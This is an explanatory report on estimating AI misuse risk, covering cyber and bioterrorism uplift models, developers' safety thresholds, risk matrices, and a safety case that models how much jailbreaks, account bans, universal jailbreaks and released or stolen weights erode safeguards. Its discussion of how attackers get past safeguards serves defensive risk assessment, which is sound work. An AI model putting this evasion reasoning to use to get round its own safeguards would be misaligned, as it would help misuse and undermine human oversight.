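At the October 2025 level, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, the scenario closest to our invoice fraud. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts, and their rationales attributed this increase to the help AI already gave with researching victims and writing personalised emails. Expected harm was significantly higher again at saturation. For sabotage of large infrastructure, for example, current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, according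 to the rationales, but a model able to solve the hardest tasks probably could.

No single factor drove the increases, and one that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract more police attention. Among the steps of an attack, AI tended to make the most difference to getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this also varied between scenarios. Knowing any one factor exactly would still leave much of the total uncertainty.

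Efficacy rose in seven scenarios at the October 2025 level, but not in data breaches or state espionage. Volume rose most for amateur phishing and data breaches. The evidence for target uplift was weak. More ransomware gangs attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The number of attackers grew more for large infrastructure facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

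In two scenarios, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts' view that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. This is plausible for a skilled team with good tools of its own, although such a team could stop using an AI model that hindered it.

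The other reason is that the simulated experts were shown wide, lopsided baseline ranges but often replied with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose the damage per attack is most likely to be $200,000, with limits of $50,000 and $2 million. The PERT mean is ($50,000 + 4 × $200,000 + $2 million)/6 = $475,000. If the estimate with AI has the same peak but limits of $150,000 and $300,000, the mean drops to about $208,000. Expected damage falls by more than half, even though the most likely damage is unchanged. The same fault lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, so some of the reported increases may be too small.

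Asking experts directly how AI would change the upper limit could reduce this problem. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The October 2025 level no longer represents the state of the art. Months later, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, and models have improved since. The seven-out-of-nine result is therefore historical. It is less clear how close today's models are to the saturation level, because completing a simulated attack doesn't show that a model can reliably solve every task in two other benchmarks.

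### The risk of an epidemic started by one person

Biological attacks need a different version of the formula, because a successful attack of this kind has never happened and there is no yearly number of attempts to start from. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead starts from the number of people who might be able to carry one out. He works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, and his model covers only individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with a virus. It multiplies six factors:

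1. the number of people with a given education and enough money
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory trial
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science and technology graduates who can make an influenza virus. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes nobody has added safeguards in response. The table gives his central estimates for the factors that change.

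| Group | People | Could make a known virus, without → with AI | Would try each year, per million capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or technology | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Everyone else with enough money | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20% in both cases, and the average death toll at 2.5 million. Another scenario adds an AI system that helps discover viruses capable of causing an outbreak comparable to COVID-19, which raises these figures to 30% and 10 million. The results, with 90% ranges in brackets, are:

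| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| AI also helps discover viruses | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

When AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people lack a PhD, and Righetti considers them less likely to try. Much of the increase still depends on his assumption that a better chance of success would tempt more of them to try. If the last column of his table of assumptions stayed at its baseline values, the chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 40% lower. A laboratory trial can't test that assumption because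 it measures only what people are able to do.

Increases in ability and willingness also cause more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Righetti finds that deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes. They stay below 33,000 if only the share who would try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

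Righetti calls the figures in the last column expected deaths, but they are medians of his simulations. Multiplying his central estimates for the baseline gives 0.15% × 2.5 million = 3,750 deaths a year, compared with the median of 2,000. The mean is probably higher still. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a heavy tail, ranges this wide imply means about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with AI help in the laboratory and with planning. His estimates are comparable with another study's expected deaths only if both use the same kind of average.

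Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and could have anchored on his numbers, so their agreement supports the model less than independent estimates would have. Some of their individual ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew along the chain, from about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people to a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic and a factor of 1,000 for deaths.

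These scenarios are conditional, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices did not find the ten-point increase that the first scenario requires. That trial tested mid-2025 models on separate parts of the work, whereas Righetti's condition concerns a complete three-month project. A future trial could therefore still meet the condition.

In July 2026 Righetti and John Halstead published GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models the threat from programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

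### Weak baselines and perfect access

All these calculations start from a baseline, and the data for it are poor. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and Murray and colleagues found widely differing values for the same statistic. An error in the baseline distorts the total more than the ratio. If the invented case really had 200 ransomware gangs instead of 100, and AI still increased their number by 30%, the harm would double to $4.0 million without AI and $13.7 million with it, but the ratio between them would still be 3.4.

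The total cost of cybercrime matters when someone decides how much extra harm is acceptable. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that current estimates vary widely. If cybercrime costs the world $100 billion a year, AI has to increase that by 1% to add $1 billion, but if it costs $1 trillion, 0.1% is enough. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes the uplift that would add $1 billion or $10 billion.

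Some of the baseline data may already include the effects of AI. SaferAI defines its baseline as a world where AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study, but many of its statistics come from the two or three years before the study. Murray and colleagues argue that few attackers used AI much in that period. If some attackers did benefit from AI, the baseline is too high, so the estimated uplift is too low.

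An analyst can't use a ratio for an attack that nobody currently attempts, and has to propose an absolute number of new attackers instead. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different and harder problem.

The estimates with AI assume that every attacker uses the system and can access all of its dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that determined users can still get past the safeguards of frontier models. They suggest multiplying by the probability of access once safeguards improve. That factor should apply only to the marginal risk, because gangs without access can still attack without AI. If 40% of the gangs in the invented case got access and were otherwise typical, the yearly harm would be $2.0 million + 0.4 × $4.9 million ≈ $4.0 million.

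### Attackers and defenders who react

The formula treats its factors as independent, but attackers and defenders respond to each other, so a change in one factor can change another. If a higher chance of success attracted 260 gangs instead of 130, the harm in the invented case would be $13.7 million. If defenders instead pushed the chance of success back down to 2%, the harm would be $4.6 million. SaferAI left out such defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

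A commenter, Fabien, raised both reactions under SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. He argued that they could change the result so much that it would be better to ask experts directly for the total damage. Experts could then use everything they know, including how governments might respond to a wave of attacks. He also thought that agreement on narrow questions was a poor reason to prefer them, because experts might agree on every step and still reject the model that combines the steps. The result then wouldn't show their disagreement.

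SaferAI's team agreed that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. They could model some of the dependence with *copulas*, functions that specify how strongly uncertain quantities move together without changing each quantity's own probability distribution. Suppose the gangs make either 500 or 1,500 attempts a year, and each success costs either $100,000 or $300,000. The two values in each pair are equally likely, and 2% of attempts succeed. Expected harm is $4 million if the two quantities are independent, $5 million if the higher number of attempts always comes with the higher cost, and $3 million if it always comes with the lower cost. A copula lets the analyst model any of these cases or something in between.

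But the experts would have to answer even more questions to estimate the strength of the connection, and the team was not sure that a badly estimated copula would be better than none. A copula also describes only a fixed pattern of dependence, so it would not show how attackers and defenders change their behaviour after the first big attack. The team said this static quality was probably the biggest drawback of its models for now.

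They defended their approach by saying that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leaves each expert imagining a different scenario. A single total also can't show which factor is responsible for the risk. They hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct estimates of the total to find unrealistic parts of the detailed model, but so far they have lacked the experts' time and the money to pay for it.

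Rare catastrophes are hard to estimate with either kind of question. Murray and colleagues doubt that experts can account for them intuitively when giving a range, and recommend modelling the tail separately. Most of Righetti's sources on past epidemics, for example, imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without the few events that kill more than 100 million people.

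## Qualitative ratings compared with quantitative estimates

Developers' safety policies make little visible use of calculations like SaferAI's and Righetti's. The policies describe dangerous abilities in words, and experts then judge whether a new model has them. A rating such as "high" or "significant" is *qualitative*, while a probability or an expected loss is *quantitative*. Analysts can produce either from the same evidence, but a rating may hide what they disagree about, and a number may make them seem to know more than they do.

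### Scenarios and panels

A qualitative analysis often starts with a written scenario. Suppose a gang uses an AI model to study a hospital's suppliers, sends an invoice in the name of one of them, and moves the money before the real supplier complains. An accountant might object that the hospital needs two signatures to change a supplier's bank details. This objection improves the threat model without anyone having to estimate a probability.

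A panel of experts may then judge whether an AI model would make the scenario possible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process in which the company runs automated tests, adds evidence from expert red-teaming and outside evaluators, and reaches a "holistic judgment" on whether the model has crossed a threshold. A low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't rule out the ability.

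The "cannot rule out" rule is cautious and can be applied without estimating a probability. But the phrase could describe a 1% chance or a 60% chance, which might call for different precautions.

### What four developers count as dangerous

The table summarises thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's framework, which starts from catastrophic outcomes. For Google and Meta, it gives the rule each company uses to set its thresholds.

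| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that lets people with basic training create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the technical work on a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
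| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them | No matching threshold |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | No matching threshold |
| Google | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths, plus a lower level for significant harm | The same rule, without the lower level |
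| Meta | Outcomes that nobody could cause without general-purpose AI, listed separately for less skilled and highly skilled attackers | The same rule; one outcome is large-scale financial loss through scams |

OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly specific about the attacker, but much less specific about how much help a model must give to meet a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic training (an invented figure), that range runs from 100 new attackers to a million. The commentary also objects to the word "automating" in the cyber threshold, because a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything.

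Anthropic puts rough numbers on parts of its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and scarce specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This gives evaluators a fairly clear question to ask, whether such a team would still need to recruit a specialist. The threshold for non-novel weapons uses the word "significantly" without a comparable test.

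Small differences in wording can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons requires help with both obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's High threshold requires only help with creating one. A model that helped someone create a weapon but not deploy it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

Meta and OpenAI both use the "net new" criterion described earlier, which requires that the model's help be unique and takes account of what an attack costs. Read literally, the criterion would be met by a model that made an attack 5% cheaper, because nobody could previously carry out the attack at that cost. The companies presumably have a larger change in mind, but the criterion doesn't specify how large.

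Two OpenAI policies use similar wording for very different amounts of harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The financial figures differ more than a hundredfold, yet the second of the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s three tiers for biological and chemical threats has almost the same wording as the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold. OpenAI describes these tiers as quantifying what a model can do, but the published descriptions are in words.

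A company can also change a threshold's wording when applying it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It describes the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This omits the requirements that the flaws be of every severity and that the systems be critical. Those details could decide whether a less capable model crosses the threshold, though a summary can reasonably leave them out. The wording may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI thinks the *Preparedness Framework* no longer fits the systems it is building.

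In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

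Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which builds quantitative models, and their criteria give higher scores for numerical tolerances. Their percentages are also judgements, and they acknowledge that the scoring was subjective. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies, but Google still notes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

### Risk matrices and bands

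A *risk matrix* is a common compromise between words and numbers. Analysts choose a band for how likely a harm is and another for how bad it would be, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. Here is an invented matrix for a company's yearly fraud losses.

| Chance per year | Under $1 million | $1 million to $100 million | Over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
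| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

A risk matrix is quick to fill in and helps a committee sort a long list of risks. Its main fault is that very different risks can share a cell. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000, while a 10% chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $10 million. Both belong in the middle cell, although the second risk has a thousand times the expected loss.

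A matrix can even put risks in the wrong order. A 0.9% chance of losing $90 million is rated "low", while a 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million is rated "medium". The expected losses are $810,000 and $12,100, so the risk rated lower is about 67 times as large. Ratings also can't be added together, so the company can't tell whether fifty low risks together matter more than one high risk.

Narrower bands reduce the problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes bands spanning one order of magnitude, such as 1% to 10%. If both likelihood and damage use tenfold bands, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of at most 100. The framework also has assessors trace causal chains forwards and backwards and record their reasoning with the help of a workbook. Readers can then question the choice of band as well as the final rating.

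Bands become wide again when analysts multiply them. In an invented example, an attacker must get useful help from a model (10% to 100% likely), carry out the attack (1% to 10%) and get past the defences (1% to 10%). The chance of all three is between 0.001% and 1%. The true value is unlikely to be at either end if the three errors are independent, but the range is still too wide to show whether the risk is below a limit of 0.1%.

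### Giving written scenarios to underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a different combination, in which some people write scenarios and others quantify them. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Someone has to imagine an event in the last group before anyone can assign it a probability.

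An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost, and update their estimates when real incidents occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and then writes another story.

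The underlying model comes from insurance. If catastrophes of type *k* happen *λₖ* times a year and cost *ξₖ* each on average, the expected yearly loss is

∑ *λₖξₖ*

summed over all the types on the list. Suppose a large company suffers 20 ordinary invoice frauds a year at $50,000 each, which makes $1 million. A scenario writer then imagines criminals using AI to redirect all of the company's supplier payments for a week. If underwriters expect this once in 50 years at a cost of $100 million, it adds $2 million a year. An analyst who used only past losses would have missed two thirds of the total.

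Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This makes sense because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing may come to think it is likely. They also want the stories to include earlier actions that could have prevented the catastrophe, which gives decision-makers options to consider. Estimating the probability of a frightening story can reduce alarm as well as complacency, since the underwriters may find it very improbable.

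However, each detail added to a story lowers its probability. If there is a 2% yearly chance of a fraud like the one above, and one in ten such frauds would hit a hospital, the yearly chance of the hospital version is only 0.2%. The underwriters therefore need to know which wider class of events each story represents, and the classes must not overlap, or the total will include some losses twice.

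The procedure builds on an American programme in which insurers mainly estimate their losses from a detailed, hypothetical terrorist attack. Underwriters in the new scheme would also have to estimate the probability of unprecedented events, which is harder. The evidence that the scheme would improve risk estimates comes from a mathematical model rather than a trial with underwriters.

### The case for numbers

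Numbers help analysts find out what they disagree about. Suppose two analysts both rate the risk from our invoice fraudster as low and put his chance of success at 0.5%.

| | Clerk believes the email | Nobody phones to check | Money gets away | Success | Success if every email is believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 4% | 25% | 50% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Analyst B | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

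Analyst A thinks the fraudster fails because he writes badly, while Analyst B thinks the phone call stops him. They agree that the risk is low today but would disagree sharply about a model that writes perfect emails. Ratings of "low" alone would not have shown this disagreement, or that the company could settle much of it by checking how often its clerks make the call.

Numerical estimates can also be compared with a limit. Suppose a developer had promised to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the chance rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, which is nine times the permitted increase. If the developer reported only that the risk had "increased significantly", readers could not tell whether it had kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues add that without an explicit tolerance, a company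 defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. An explicit figure also makes it easier to notice if the company later relaxes its standards.

Finally, events can show that a numerical estimate is wrong. The median forecast failed in this way when the laboratory trial with 153 novices was run, but someone who had predicted only that AI "could significantly help novices" might have pointed to the cell culture results and claimed to be right.

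### The case for words

The strongest argument for qualitative ratings is that a decision may not need a number. If an attack requires a certain step, the attack can't be more likely to succeed than that step. An analyst who can show that attackers couldn't complete the step even with the model's help doesn't have to estimate how many people would try or how much damage they would do. Google reasons similarly when it accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its capability levels, since such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

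Developers can present this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. But the argument from a missing ability can fail if it overlooks any route to the harm, because an attacker needs only one. It can also fail if experts misjudge which steps are hard, as Hong and colleagues did with cell culture.

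Such arguments also stop working as models improve. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models had been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of their own limitations. Astra has since crossed the Critical cyber threshold, so OpenAI can no longer make that argument about Astra's cyber abilities. It has to argue instead that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, which is a question of degree, and numbers are more useful for answering it.

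Another argument for qualitative ratings is that the data are too sparse for meaningful numbers. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year. If the limit for the total risk were 0.1%, the range would extend to both sides of it, so the calculation would not settle whether the risk was acceptable. Supporters of numbers can reply that the range at least shows how little anyone knows, and that a panel calling an epidemic "unlikely" has no better data. This is a good reply as long as people quote the range, but in practice they may remember only the central figure.

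Quantitative models also leave out routes that nobody foresaw. A written argument can have the same gap, but a precise total more easily looks complete. Anthropic relies on arguments partly because it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong case for safety when a model reaches one. It admits that people could still disagree widely about what a good assessment is.

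### Choosing a method

The methods suit different decisions, and an analyst can use several of them for the same model.

| Method | Inputs | Expert effort | Output | Typical error | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Knowledge of attackers and targets | A few writers and critics | A story of how the harm happens | A vivid story seems likelier than it is | What to investigate |
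| Expert panel | Test results, red-teaming, scenarios | Meetings for each model | A shared judgement | Members use the same word for different risks | Whether a threshold may have been crossed |
| Threshold in words | A threat model and capability tests | Careful drafting, then a judgement for each model | Crossed or not crossed | "Significant" has no agreed size | When to require safeguards |
| Matrix or bands | Rough likelihood and damage | Two ratings for each risk | A rating or a range | Very different risks share a cell | Which risks to examine first |
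| Scenarios with underwriting | Stories and records of incidents | New estimates for each story | Probability and loss for each story | Overlapping stories, guessed probabilities | Whether to prepare for events without precedent |
| Full quantitative model | Baseline data, tests, expert estimates | 50 estimates per expert per round in SaferAI's ransomware study | A distribution of expected harm | Missing routes, false precision | Whether risk exceeds a limit, and which factor to reduce |

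A sensible approach is to start with scenarios, use a matrix or bands to discard the clearly minor ones, and model the rest in detail only where the result could affect a decision. Discarding borderline scenarios requires care, because a matrix can give a large risk a low rating.

There appears to be no published case in which two teams assessed the same AI model on the same evidence, one in words and the other in numbers, and reached different decisions. The invented matrix shows that this could happen, because a company following its ratings would address the smaller risk first. The closest real evidence comes from SaferAI, whose human and simulated experts gave estimates that differed in places by more than tenfold. A difference that large could change a decision, but both groups gave numbers, so it came from who made the estimates.

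## Estimating how much safeguards reduce uplift

SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, but in practice safeguards restrict that access. Getting round them takes time, and an attacker may give up before succeeding. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, estimates from that time how much uplift remains.

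### A hypothetical developer

Their safety case concerns a hypothetical developer whose model would clearly help attackers if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the model with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the attacker works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities, and screens requests and answers with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect harmful content. It bans repeat offenders and pays for reports of *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. It updates the system every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found.

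To test the safeguards, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the attack pathway, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The result is a curve for each tester showing how many requests the tester got answered after a given amount of time.

The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers and make a real effort. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire skilled testers who own no shares in the company, and to pay them for success. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, while attackers have to make the requests their plans need. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is the safer error, although too much caution would produce false alarms.

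### From hours to harm

The uplift model combines the test results with estimates from other sources.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Threat-modelling experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per success | Threat-modelling experts |
| *f*(*t*) | How long attackers are willing to work | Threat-modelling experts |
| *N*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI model | Threat-modelling experts |
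| *H*(*t*) | The same with an unprotected model | Experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Requests per day with an unprotected model | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Safeguard tests |

An attacker who makes *r* requests needs *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards he needs *E*(*r*) days more to get equally far. If *S*(*t*) is his chance of success with the protected model, then

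*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *H*(*r*/*Q*)

The output is the expected harm that the protected model adds each year:

*U* = *aD* ∫ [*S*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral averages the gain in success over attackers with different amounts of patience. (The published formula for the risk without a model prints *H* where the definitions call for *N*.)

Suppose novices make 90 requests to a model while trying to redirect a large company's supplier payments. They benefit from at most three requests a day, as in Clymer and colleagues' case, but the other figures are invented. With an unprotected model, the requests would take 30 days. Getting each one past the safeguards takes two thirds of a day, which adds 60 days, so the attempt takes three times as long.

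| How long the attacker will work | Share of attempts | No AI model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 25% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 270 days | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 0.5 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

An attacker who works for 90 days with the protected model gets as far as he would in 30 days with the unprotected one, so his chance of success is 2%. An attacker who gives up after 30 days has had only as much help as the unprotected model would give in ten, which we assume is too little to succeed.

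With 100 attempts a year and $10 million lost per success, expected annual harm is $5 million without the model, $54 million with the unprotected model and $10 million with the protected one. The unprotected model therefore adds $49 million and the protected model $5 million, so the safeguards remove about 90% of the uplift. If the developer's limit on added harm were $8 million a year, it could release the model only with the safeguards.

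### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how easily the example could cross that limit.

| Change | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $5 million |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage per success | $10 million |
| 30 days of unprotected help give a 4% chance, not 2% | $10 million |
| 10% of attackers work for 270 days, not 5%, and 65% for 30 days | $7.5 million |
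| Getting past the safeguards takes no time | $49 million |
| Each request takes 2⅔ days to get past the safeguards | $0 |

The time needed to get past the safeguards has the widest effect here. But the number of attempts and the damage may cause the most error in practice, because experts' estimates of them can differ by a factor of ten or more. They don't affect the share of uplift the safeguards remove, which stays at 90%. A developer can therefore know that its safeguards work well without knowing whether the remaining harm is below its limit.

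The formula needs a correction for the last row. If everything takes nine times as long, it gives the most patient attackers a 2% chance of success, less than the 5% they have without AI, and total uplift would be minus $4 million. A sensible attacker would stop using the AI, so analysts should use the higher of the chances with and without it.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only by saving time. They accept that some of their assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. Doing this for the number of attempts takes some care. If the protected model attracted 50 extra attempts with the same mix of patience, there would be 1.5 successes instead of 0.5, and the added harm would be $10 million. Raising *a* to 150 in the formula gives only $7.5 million, because it also raises the number of attempts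 without AI. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the number of attempts with and without AI separately.

### What an average leaves out

If a developer reports only one number, such as the average time it takes to get a harmful request answered, readers can't tell how much the safeguards would delay a particular attack. Suppose testers need 20 days to get 30 requests past either of two sets of safeguards, an average of two thirds of a day each. With the first set, every request takes the same effort. With the second, testers spend all 20 days on the first request, and the method then works for all the others. An attack that needs 90 requests would take 60 days of extra work with the first set but 20 with the second. The second set is much better against an attack that needs three requests, which would take 20 extra days instead of 2.

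Averaging over attackers causes a similar problem. If half of attackers got past the safeguards immediately and the other half needed one and a third days per request, the average would still be two thirds of a day. In the example, attackers who work for 90 days would then succeed at least 5.5% of the time, not 2%, because half of them would have the full 10% chance. An average also obscures the effect of the most persistent attackers. Those who work for 270 days make only 5% of the attempts but account for half of the remaining uplift.

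Bans increase the time an attacker needs per request, but repeatedly banning testers to measure this would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues instead let the testers continue, tell them when they would have lost an account, and add a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If an attacker loses an account every ten requests and needs five days to replace it (invented figures), bans add half a day to the average request.

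If the test system were updated only daily, a tester who found a weakness could use it on every request in the set before the next update, while an attacker can use only a few answers a day. The hypothetical developer therefore also updates the test system after every three answered requests.

### When someone shares a weakness

The calculation so far assumes that each attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards. If someone published a *universal jailbreak*, which works for a wide range of harmful requests, all of them could use it instead. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that new methods will emerge after a model's release and more people will be looking for them. A test before release can't show how well the safeguards will hold up later, so the hypothetical developer keeps testing, and its red team watches the internet and black markets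 for jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. With their example settings, annual risk took three months to exceed the limit. The developer had committed to correcting such problems within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model, so it would have acted in time.

The delay arises because attackers still have work to do. In the payments example, an attacker who has worked for 90 days has a 2% chance of success. He needs another 180 days to raise it to 10% with the safeguards in place, compared with another 60 days without them.

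The three-month figure depends on the chosen settings and on the assumption that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. The argument also fails for quick attacks. Our invoice fraudster needs only a few emails and could send them the day he reads about the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is more helpful than no model.

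### Released and stolen weights

Everything the hypothetical developer does after release depends on keeping the model on its own servers. If a developer publishes the weights instead, malicious users can train away the model's refusals and, as Zhang notes, switch off outside filters and monitoring. The developer also cannot ban these users or update their copies.

In the uplift model, the time attackers spend getting around safeguards on each request becomes time spent once, at the start, removing them. If every attacker needed 20 days to remove the safeguards, those who give up after 30 days would still fail, because they would have only ten days left to use the model without them. *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero once somebody shares a copy without safeguards. The added harm in the example then rises to $49 million a year, and the developer can't reduce it by restricting access.

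Even so, removable safeguards may be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models their effect on opportunistic users, who may not bother to remove them, and weighs it against the inconvenience to defenders. With invented figures, if opportunistic misuse would cause $10 million in harm and safeguards prevented 60% of it but cost defenders $4 million, the net benefit would be $2 million. If they cost defenders $7 million, the net loss would be $1 million.

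A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, which lowers *H*(*t*) instead of raising *E*(*r*). Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to do this, removing harmful material from the training data and erasing knowledge after training. How well removal works is an open question, and current erasure methods are fragile.

Theft of the weights has the same effect as their release for anyone who holds a stolen copy. The developer can still protect the version on its servers, but this doesn't restrict the thieves or anyone they share the weights with. The safety case excludes this scenario on the grounds that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That is a strong claim if the possible thieves include intelligence agencies, so a developer would need separate evidence about its security.

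### When another model will do

Safeguards on one model can't reduce an attacker's chances below what he could achieve with another. Suppose a free open-weight model gives the three groups of attackers in the example chances of 0.5%, 3% and 12%. All three do better with it than with the protected model, so they switch. They succeed 1.7 times in 100 attempts, and expected harm is $17 million. The safeguards on the new model still prevent $37 million of harm, because without them the total would be $54 million, but making them stronger would not prevent any more. If the free model were as good as the new one, the safeguards would prevent no harm.

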